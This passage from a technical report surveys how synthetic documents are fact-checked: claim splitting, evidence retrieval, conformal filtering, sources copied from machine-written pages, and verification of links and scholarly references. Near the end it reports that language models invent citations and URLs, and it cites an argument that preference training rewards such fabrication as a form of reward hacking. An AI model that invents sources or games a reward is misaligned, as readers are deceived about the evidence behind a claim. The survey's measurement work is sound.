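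Missing context is harder to measure, because a claim can look complete when it isn't. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care, and the verifier would reject the claim although the original sentence was right. To measure this problem, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. Using Google, they found that the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% to 13.0% of those from the other methods. Some of these differences come from the test itself, since a more detailed claim is harder to support.

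### How the split changes the score

Suppose everything in the Arden Bank sentence is right except the amount. The sentence scores 0% if it is checked as one unit and 80% if it is split into five claims. If the splitter also wrote "Arden Bank is a bank", "The Norland Financial Authority issues fines" and "March 2024 is a date", the score would rise to 87.5%, though the text is the same.

Real texts show the same effect. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46% of the sentences and 72% of the claims were correct. Part of the gap arises because they removed subjective statements from the claims but not from the sentences.

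Restoring context also changes the score. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) tested different combinations of splitting, restoring context and verifying on biographies from Min and colleagues' 12 language models. The average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5% across combinations. With the same FActScore verifier, it ranged from 33.0% without restored context to 47.7% with it.

Wanner and colleagues explain that splitting text into claims conflicts with restoring each claim's context, because splitting isolates one fact while restoring context adds others. "He was a director" is too vague to check, but "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" contains several facts, including the wrong decade. A verifier that rejects the longer version would therefore reject the true claim that he was a director. Added context can also inflate a score if an easy fact, such as a person's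 nationality, is repeated across many claims. Their solution, DnDScore, gives the verifier both versions and instructs it to judge only the short one, using the long one to interpret it.

Removing repeated claims has little effect on the score. A filter that kept only distinct and informative claims cut the average number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, while the score for bare claims fell from 33.0% to 32.3%. The main benefit is that the verifier has about 45% fewer claims to check.

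A figure like "92% factual precision" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the documents were split into claims. A developer who changes the splitter would have to reset the cut-off for accepting documents.

### Whether splitting helps the verifier

Splitting should make verification easier, because a short claim is simpler to compare with evidence. Experiments disagree about whether it does.

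*MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting claims into two to four atomic facts each and comparing every fact with the same document. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-4 and went up or down for smaller verifiers, while splitting took two to four times as much computation. On claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved the main score by 31.6%, though some errors came from splitting too finely or too little. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims hurt verification because sub-questions about side issues misdirected the verifier's reasoning. Its system already covered each claim's different aspects by generating several lines of reasoning.

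Differences in the evidence may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim raised the F1 score by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence. On the same dataset, splitting made almost no difference when the parts reused the evidence for the whole claim, which fits MiniCheck's result. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.07. These results suggest that splitting helps mainly when a checker searches separately for each claim, as it would for the Arden Bank fine and the history of larger penalties.

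Under a common rule, a text passes only if every claim in it passes, so splitting a true text into more claims makes it more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will reject 34% of entirely true texts with 8 claims and 69% of those with 23.

Splitting a document into too few claims can let errors through. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed rules handle text badly when the density of facts varies, and proposes DyDecomp, a model that learns when to split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) tested DyDecomp on long Copilot answers. DyDecomp produced fewer than two claims per answer, so errors stayed hidden among true statements. It passed 92% of the unsupported answers and wrongly rejected only 6% of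 the supported ones. The 2026 paper's own splitter produced about 31 claims per answer, passed 50% of the unsupported answers and wrongly rejected 39% of the supported ones. DyDecomp still got the higher F1 score on these answers, so F1 alone would be a poor guide for keeping false documents out of a corpus.

Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split text into claims at the level of detail that suits its verifier. The training rewarded claims for leading to correct verdicts and for being clear, complete in context and free of additions, as judged by another model. Rewarding correct verdicts alone produced fewer, coarser claims and did worse on an unfamiliar dataset. Across six tests, the full method averaged 8.1 claims per text and a macro-F1 of 71.8, which weights supported and unsupported texts equally. FActScore's splitter averaged 22.9 claims and scored 65.5,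 and VeriScore's averaged 8.3 and scored 69.8. FActScore's claims covered the text well but overlapped heavily, and some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

ElementCheck, by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), avoids splitting sentences when it can. It draws a graph of each sentence, with people, organizations, dates and other entities as points and a line between any two that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If the lines join all the points and no two points are more than three steps apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, rewrites the unresolved ones as fuller claims and searches again. ElementCheck had the best average results with five language models on three datasets, one of which its developers built.

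The Arden Bank sentence would probably stay whole under this method, because everything in it relates to the fine. The verifier would then see the full wording, including "after". But if it rejected the sentence, the developer wouldn't know whether to correct the amount, the date or the superlative. Splitting lets a developer repair or delete one bad claim and keep the rest, which may be the best reason to split training documents even when accuracy doesn't improve. Claims also seem to leave less room for interpretation than sentences. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of Gemini's verdicts, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

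### What no single claim contains

Checking each claim in a long document can still miss several kinds of error, including contradictions between distant sections. If a report puts a bank's losses at $40 million in its introduction and $60 million in its conclusion, a verifier with good evidence will reject at least one figure. But a verifier that finds no evidence for either will mark both as unverifiable and miss the contradiction. The methods above compare claims only with outside evidence, not with each other. Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, as a document with 400 claims has 79,800 pairs. Removing duplicate claims could even hide the conflict, because similarity scores change little when only a number differs.

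Splitting a document into claims can also lose the reasoning that connects them. A document might say that the authority appointed a new director in 2023, that fines doubled in 2024, and that the director's tougher approach therefore worked. The first two statements are easy to check. The third is an interpretation, so a selection step may drop it as uncheckable, but the model will still train on it. Checking it would require judging whether the conclusion follows from the facts, which is a different task from finding support for a claim.

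A splitter can keep some causal links if it looks for them. Magomere and colleagues' method has the model list relations such as cause, time, comparison and attribution before splitting a sentence, then keep them in the claims. CREDENCE instead has a grammar rule that marks a claim with a "because" clause for splitting. Neither approach fully handles the Arden Bank sentence, where the cause is only implied. A splitter that wrote "because" would add a statement that the sentence doesn't make, and one that kept "after" would leave a claim that is true even if the warnings had nothing to do with the fine. Such wording may still affect what a model learns, which a later section discusses.

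An omission leaves no claim to check. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she regained it and became queen. The biography still has high precision. VeriScore's recall wouldn't necessarily catch the omission, because it counts a text's supported claims without identifying which claims are missing. Min and colleagues also warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that deceives by implication. The same limit would apply to a synthetic article that reports the Arden Bank fine but omits that the bank had already repaid its customers.

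When a document is based on a source passage, a developer could also split the source into claims and look for any that the new document lacks. Most would be missing for good reason, since a rewrite for beginners is supposed to leave things out. A person or model would still have to decide which omissions change the meaning.

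## Finding evidence for each claim

A verifier judges a claim against whatever evidence it receives, so a search that returns the wrong page can cause a wrong verdict even when the verifier reasons well. Finding the evidence, known as retrieval, usually takes five steps:

1. Write a query. VeriScore simply searches Google for the claim itself, though Song and colleagues found that this can fail for long, complex claims.
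2. Search. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, favors passages that share words with the query, especially rare words. Embedding search represents the query and each passage as lists of numbers and compares them, so a page about a "penalty" can match a query about a "fine".
3. Rank the results. A reranker, a small model that reads the claim and a passage together, can reorder them by relevance.
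4. Choose passages that fit within the verifier's reading limit.
5. Give the verifier the claim and the passages.

For example, the system in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) splits documents into chunks of 15 sentences, drops chunks with an embedding similarity below 0.4, reranks the rest and keeps the top five.

Many systems combine keyword and embedding search. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merge the two rankings by giving each passage $d$ the score

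$$\frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{embedding}}(d)}$$

where $r$ is the passage's position in each list, counting from zero. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 0.0323, slightly more than one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0312). In a collection of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, the combined search gave the verifier all the annotated evidence for 109 of 128 claims. Keyword search alone did so for 86.

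Claims from the same sentence can often be checked against the same page, so searching separately for each one wastes effort. *VeriFastScore* searches once per sentence and checks all the claims in a single model call. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when the model's confidence is low, and stores the evidence for reuse.

### Where to look

A checker can compare claims with the exact source passage, a fixed collection such as a copy of Wikipedia, or the open web, and each comparison reveals different errors.

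| Evidence | Errors it can expose | Errors it usually can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact source passage | Details that the generator added or changed | Errors and outdated facts in the source |
| Fixed trusted corpus | Source errors that the corpus contradicts | Errors about recent events or subjects it doesn't cover, and errors it contains |
| Open web | Errors about recent or obscure subjects, including outdated facts | Errors that many pages repeat, or that only private or paywalled records would reveal |

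Checkers can also combine the original document with pages from the web. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tests each claim in a summary against both. A true statement that the generator added can then pass because the web supports it. That is fine if the developer wants true text, but it hides a departure from the source. Recording which evidence supported each claim would let the developer check truth and faithfulness to the source separately.

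A curated collection works best when someone has already checked the claim. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had rated on a six-point scale. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. Adding summaries of PolitiFact's articles to web search raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.16.

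But those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models often only had to find the verdict and repeat it. Most claims in a synthetic textbook have no such fact-check.

### Searching for an amount and a superlative

In the Arden Bank example, a search for "Norland Financial Authority Arden Bank fine" should find a press release that gives the correct amount. The checker only has to confirm that the release describes the same fine, since the bank may have paid others.

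The claim that this was the authority's largest penalty up to March 2024 is harder to verify, because a search could miss a larger fine. Suppose a search for "Norland Financial Authority record fine" finds a 2021 article about a record $9 million penalty. The article doesn't cover 2022 or 2023, so the checker could then look for the authority's annual reports. If those list every penalty, the article and the reports together would support the claim. If the 2022 report is missing, the checker still can't verify the claim.

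If the authority calls the penalty the largest so far in its press release, that one page would be enough evidence, provided the checker trusts the authority's account of its own history. A larger fine in 2025 would leave the dated claim true but make the document's "to date" false.

### Longer passages and repeated searches

SAFE handles claims like this by searching repeatedly. The model writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query before giving a verdict. The evaluator in *FactAlign* (2024) follows the same design and can repeat the query and search steps to collect more evidence.

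Finding evidence for each claim takes many searches. When Wang and colleagues ran SAFE on answers averaging 465 words, it extracted about 94 claims and made about 94 searches per answer, or about one search per claim. Repeating the searches would multiply that total.

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve the evidence from each search. Many systems give the verifier only the snippets on a search results page, which averaged 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence. A snippet might mention the Arden fine but stop before the amount. FaStfact downloads the full pages, which averaged 7,054 words, splits them into chunks and uses BM25 to pick the most relevant ones.

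FaStFact reduces searches by first having the model judge each claim from memory. It accepts a definite verdict if the model assigns it a high enough probability, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used a cut-off of 0.995. This is risky for training data because the generator and the checker may have learned the same popular error, in which case the checker would confidently pass the false claim without searching.

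On 400 annotated answers, FaStFact gave an average factuality score of 0.780, close to the 0.792 from human annotations. VeriScore's average of 0.899 and SAFE's of 0.960 were too high. The score also depends on how many claims each method extracts, so longer passages may not explain the difference. FaStFact's score was also too high on biographies, at 0.677 compared with 0.522 from the annotations.

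A more direct comparison by Wang and colleagues found no benefit from longer passages. They changed the evidence while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and also tested the effect of ElementCheck's second round of searches, for the unresolved parts of a sentence. These are the error rates for sentences, calculated from their results:

| Evidence | Miss rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | 84% | 5% |
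| 20 snippets | 89% | 3% |
| Chunks from five full pages | 91% | 7% |
| 10 snippets, then new searches for unresolved parts | 48% | 11% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in additional text can distract the verifier. The second round caught many more errors, though it also rejected twice as many supported sentences. Some of the gain may come from judging smaller parts rather than from the new searches.

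### How search changed verdicts on machine-written news

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, March 2025) tested whether search helps a model check machine-written articles. The researchers had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM, write 92 news stories from prompts containing an error about the event, time, place or people involved, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They then extracted and checked 1,337 claims by hand.

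They then had GPT-4o judge the 697 claims from its own articles, first from memory and then with the top five Google results for each claim. Of these claims, 165 were true and 532 were false. "Correct" in this table means the right verdict for the right reason:

| Result | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 69% |
| Wrong | 4.7% | 13% |
| No assessment | 45% | 16% |
| Correct on true claims | 87% | 67% |
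| Correct on false claims | 38% | 70% |
| False-flag rate | 2.4% | 15% |
| Miss rate | 5.5% | 13% |

With search, GPT-4o gave definite verdicts more often, but the share of them that were wrong rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. When it relied on memory, the model did much better on true claims than on false ones, but this advantage disappeared with search.

Local news was harder to verify than national news. When GPT-4o judged claims in its own articles from memory, it failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 39% of national claims and 80% of local ones, mostly because it gave no assessment. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because national events appear more often in training data. They didn't report this comparison for verification with search.

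Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 were traced to irrelevant results, 10 to a lack of results and 27 to faulty reasoning. An irrelevant result can lead to accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. If a different regulator fined Arden Bank $12 million, an article about that fine could seem to support a false claim that the Norland authority imposed it. An article about a smaller, earlier fine by the Norland authority could make the true amount look wrong.

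A lack of results is also risky. Google returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were right. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list of results prompted the model to guess "false". That guess is usually right when 76% of the claims are false, but in a corpus where most claims are true, it would mainly flag true claims as false.

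### A newer test with larger collections

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues studied this problem more closely by having a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 claims from three benchmarks. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims checked against Wikipedia, while AVeriTeC contains real-world claims checked against the web. The model first searched small collections containing only the annotators' evidence, then all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages.

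| Benchmark | Accuracy with small collection | Accuracy with full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, the model got 101 of the 128 claims that the evidence could settle right, both with the small collections and with all of Wikipedia. Its accuracy fell only on the 65 claims that annotators had marked as unverifiable, where it got 49 right with the small collections but 14 with all of Wikipedia. Of the 51 it got wrong with all of Wikipedia, it called 48 supported or refuted.

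The small collections often contained nothing about the subject of an unverifiable claim, so the model abstained. Wikipedia had pages on the subject, and the model gave a definite verdict even though those pages didn't settle the claim. A synthetic document that invents a detail about a real company or agency would create the same situation. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can fabricate claims about real institutions that a search agent can't verify without experts or private data.

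On AVeriTeC, the evidence was often missing. Of 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the archive, and the search delivered all the cited pages to the verifier for only 6.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested two systems that can ask follow-up questions and search again. These used roughly two to five times as many model calls as the basic system, but changed accuracy by only −2 to +3 points. Rerunning the basic system could change accuracy by more than that. This seems to conflict with the gain Wang and colleagues found from new searches. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues checked sentences with several facts, where a new search could target the unresolved part. Another is that the newer test had only about 100 claims per benchmark, too few to detect a small improvement.

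### Conflicting and outdated sources

Some checkers ignore disagreement between sources. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it, so one mistaken page could outweigh nine correct ones. Other systems, including *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) and FaStFact, have a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. Under this report's three verdicts, a claim is unverifiable if the checker can't resolve the conflict.

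The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested can't return a verdict of supported or refuted if the model marks some passages as supporting the claim and others as refuting it. With the small collections, this rule overrode five verdicts, all of them wrong. But models still handle conflicting evidence badly. No system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

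Many apparent conflicts between sources arise because the sources describe different times. An article from 2021 and one from 2024 may name different chief executives for the same company, and both can be right. A checker should therefore record the date each claim refers to and the date of each piece of evidence. If the document says "the current chief executive", the checker needs recent evidence, or the developer can add a date to the sentence.

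If two sources give different dates for an event, the checker can trace each date to its origin. The regulator's penalty notice is better evidence for the size of a fine than a news article summarizing the notice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that retrieval systems track where evidence comes from, how recent it is and how varied the sources are, as well as the accuracy of their answers.

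### Setting a threshold with an error guarantee

A developer could also keep only the claims for which the search found closely matching evidence. Conformal methods use labeled examples to choose the cut-off, with a guarantee about how often errors get through. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply one to answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. Each claim $c$ gets the score

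$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D} \big[\operatorname{sim}(x, d)\,\operatorname{sim}(c, d)\big]_+$$

Here $x$ is the question, $D$ is the set of retrieved documents, and $\operatorname{sim}$ is the similarity of two embeddings. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A claim scores highly if some document is close to both the question and the claim. The method then sets the threshold as follows:

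1. Collect $n$ answers and label every claim as supported or not.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are supported, and stay so at any higher threshold.
3. Sort these $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold.

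If the new answer comes from the same source as the labeled ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so the chance that all its remaining claims are supported is at least $1-\alpha$. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labeled answers at a time. For a 5% error rate, the threshold's position in the ranking is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the worst of the 30 answers sets the threshold.

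The guarantee assumes that the labeled and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if all were random draws from one source. Changing the generator or subject could break this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct, and in this experiment a language model supplied them.

Rehman and Yeh tested two models on three question-answering datasets. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With the filter set to a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% were, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, fewer than 10% of answers had any claims left, and only 72% of those were fully supported.

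The score measures similarity, which barely changes when one detail is wrong, as in SynPro's faithfulness test. So a threshold strict enough to remove a claim with the wrong amount would probably also remove the correct version and many other claims.

### When the evidence copies the error

Ten web pages that agree may all depend on one source. If three pages each had an independent 5% chance of giving the same wrong date, all three would give it about once in 8,000 cases. If two of them copied the third, all three would be wrong once in 20 cases.

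Language models make such copies easy to produce. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated the effect on search. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages and had a small model write 20 new articles, each combining some of the originals. They then added the new articles to the original pages one at a time. Once 67% of the pages were synthetic, about 80% of the top ten results were synthetic too.

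The accuracy of answers based on these results barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.7% with keyword ranking and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model ranked the pages. A developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence had become machine-written. The synthetic articles were right more often than the originals, 67% of the time versus 52%. But they add no independent evidence, so an error in one original could be repeated in several articles that appear to confirm it separately.

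Yu and colleagues also added articles with deliberately altered names and facts. With keyword ranking, these articles made up 19% of the top results at the end of the simulation, while ranking by a language model kept them below 0.1%. The language model may be worse at filtering out otherwise good articles that contain accidental errors. The simulation can't show how much machine-written text a search of the live web would return.

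AI-written encyclopedias create the same problem while looking authoritative. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, included articles labeled as adapted from Wikipedia. If such an article agrees with Wikipedia, the two should count as one source. Similarly, checking SYNTH against Wikipedia would mostly test whether the text is faithful to its seed passages, which come from Wikipedia.

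A checker can reduce the risk by counting independent sources rather than pages, and by excluding sites that republish the synthetic corpus it is checking. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends using curated collections for critical subjects and searching the open web only under explicit rules about provenance and confidence. For older facts, a web archive from before language models became common avoids most machine-written copies, but it still contains human errors and has nothing about later events.

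## Checking citations

A citation adds a claim about where the information comes from. For example, an agency may have fined Arden Bank $12 million, but "according to the agency's 2024 enforcement review" is still false if no such review exists or the fine isn't in it. A checker who finds the fine in a press release would mark the sentence as supported and miss the false citation.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written research reports, asks its judge for separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge bases the citation verdict only on the cited source, so good evidence from elsewhere can't make up for a bad citation.

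### Six tests

| Test | What can run it | How the citation of the review could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work or page exist? | A program | The agency never published a 2024 review. |
| Can the checker reach it? | A program | The agency has moved the file, or its site blocks automated requests. |
| Are the details right? | A program, with a person or model for near matches | The review is from 2023, or another agency wrote it. |
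| Is it on the topic? | A judge | It covers insurers and not banks. |
| Does it support this claim? | A judge | It lists the fine as $1.2 million. |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | A program | The article quotes a sentence that isn't in the review. |

The topic and support tests are expensive because a judge, either a person or a language model, has to read both texts. A program can search for a quotation as soon as it has the source, so a developer would normally run that check before paying for a judge.

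If a cited work doesn't exist, the checker has nothing more to test, but if the checker merely can't access it, the citation is unverifiable, because the work might well support the claim. CompareDR likewise instructs its judge not to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, ran the first two tests on a large scale. They used 53,090 web addresses from answers to 100 research questions, and 168,021 from three models' answers to 2,177 expert-written questions in 32 fields. They checked each address in two steps:

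1. Request the page. An error or no response means that the address doesn't resolve. The researchers made an exception for the error code that means "access forbidden", which many working sites send to automated visitors.
2. Look up each address that doesn't resolve in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it has none, the address counts as invented.

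On the research questions, 5% to 18% of each model's addresses didn't resolve, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Didn't resolve | Apparently invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
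| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The ten systems account for only 23,269 of the 53,090 addresses. The rest apparently came from 13 other systems that the researchers excluded, for example because their output showed no sign of real searching.

A dead link points to a real source, and the checker may be able to read an archived copy. An invented link often means that the model made up an address instead of copying one from its search results. Rao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 and three related models, which had no dead links, did this. On the expert-written questions, the share of addresses that didn't resolve ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

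Checking addresses against the archive can cause errors in both directions. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a real page it never saved counts as invented. Some sites return an ordinary-looking page for any address, and if the archive saved one of those, an invented address counts as a dead link. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but unsaved pages inflate those rates, so the true rates could be lower.

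A later study gives some evidence that this happens. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to chats donated by 613 people and to answers from newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 1% to 2% of the addresses appeared to be invented. Some of those came from the models' search results, so they were probably real pages that the archive had missed, since search engines normally return pages that exist. Newer models may also invent fewer links, but the two studies used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop is real progress.

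### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a program, urlhealth, that runs the same kind of check. The models answered 435 questions and could replace bad links before finishing each answer. The share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more detailed breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, perhaps because it counts links the model proposed and later dropped.

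The method needs a model that acts on urlhealth's results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that urlhealth had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad.

urlhealth couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, usually because a site refused the request. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser. About 32% loaded, 57% led to a paywall or another block on a working site, and 11% were dead. They conclude that 89% were live or blocked but accessible. However, a publisher's site may show the same block for every address, including one for an article that doesn't exist, so a block doesn't show that the page is real. Many of these sites belong to academic publishers, so a checker can look up the article in a bibliographic index instead. Checking whether a blocked page supports a claim is harder, because the verifier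 can't read the page.

### References to scholarly works

A checker can compare a scholarly reference's title, authors, journal, year and often an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) against indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex, which store these details for millions of works.

References that a generator writes from memory, with no search results to copy from, are much worse than the links above. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They looked for each title in four indexes and reviewed the near matches by hand. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work they couldn't find.

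The rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references. Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share of any model, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%. The task may be harder than usual, because 50 of the passages contained an invented reference when they were published.

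The way developers train models may be one reason so few decline. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that training on people's preferences rewards answers that look supported. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it.

A reference with a real title can still have other details wrong, so a checker has to compare the rest of the reference with the record behind its identifier. Among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% had the right year, but only 51.7% had the right author list. The models usually gave the correct first author and made up the others, so a program that compares only the title and first author would miss most of these errors. Other references combined a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one case, an article on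 heart disease had the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

Small choices in the matching rule can change the result a great deal. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models and scored each against three indexes:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

Here $T$, $A$ and $Y$ measure how well the title, authors and year match, each from 0 to 1. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as invented. By this rule, 41.7% of the citations were invented, and the rate for individual models ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%.

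Those figures are probably far too high. More than half of the citations counted as invented scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations with those scores, it found 71 were real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall rate to 17.4% and the range to 9.3%–23.8%. The formula is also a poor test of details, because a perfect title and year score 80 even if every author is wrong.

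### Agreement between models

Naser also found that models tend to name the same real works but invent different fake ones. Titles given by only one model were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for three or more. Asking one model the same question three times also helped. Titles that came up at least twice were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that came up once.

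The result for several models may partly reflect the study's design, because some prompts supplied a list of real papers, and models that picked the same title from it would appear to agree. Agreement also favors famous works. For every model, the real papers it cited had a median of at least 359 citations, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. A developer who kept only the references that several models agree on would lose many sound but obscure ones.

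Looking up a title in an index also takes less compute than running three models. Agreement among models would be most useful for works that the indexes don't cover, but Naser used indexes to decide what was real, so we can't tell from the study how well agreement works there.

Naser also concludes that models invent citations only when asked for them, because none appeared in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so a developer can't assume that a generator will leave citations out when the prompt doesn't forbid them.

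### False alarms on real references

A cited work that is missing from an index may still be real, but too new or in a field that the index covers badly. The pipeline in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) therefore looks up references in OpenAlex first and sends only the unresolved ones to a model that can search the web.

A web search can seem to confirm an invented reference, because other pages may have copied it. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a reference to a nonexistent survey of ways to deploy language models. Several checkers running on GPT-5.6 Luna failed on it, and one cited a web page that repeated the title and authors. The identifier belonged to a different paper, and no bibliographic record had the title. Invented references are becoming more common. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found that 1 in 277 papers in early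 2026 had at least one invented reference, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the checkers that failed on the survey. The checker tests whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. It first compares a reference with those it has already verified, then searches the web and finally consults scholarly databases. The first step is risky because it relies on a similarity threshold, which can miss a single wrong detail, as in SynPro's faithfulness test.

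The researchers tested CiteAudit and several general models on altered references and on references from real manuscripts:

| Checker and test set | Miss rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, altered references | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| CiteAudit, real manuscripts | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2, altered references | 8.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, real manuscripts | 21.6% | 47.7% |

GPT-5.2 passed all 3,586 genuine references in the first set, which came from clean database entries, but flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine ones in the second. References in manuscripts often have missing fields or odd formatting. A developer should therefore test a citation checker on references in the form the generator writes.

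When invented references are rare, even a 5.2% false-flag rate can make most flags wrong. If 1% of 10,000 references were invented, CiteAudit would catch about 95 of those 100 but also flag about 510 genuine ones, so 84% of its flags would be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a set of 2,526 references for comparing such checkers, mentions that automatic screening of 2026 submissions to the ICLR machine-learning conference had a significant false-positive rate.

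### Real sources that don't support the claim

Many citations pass every test so far and still fail to back the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program extracted each cited sentence and downloaded the source, and a judge model then assessed whether the source was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are six of the models:

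| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

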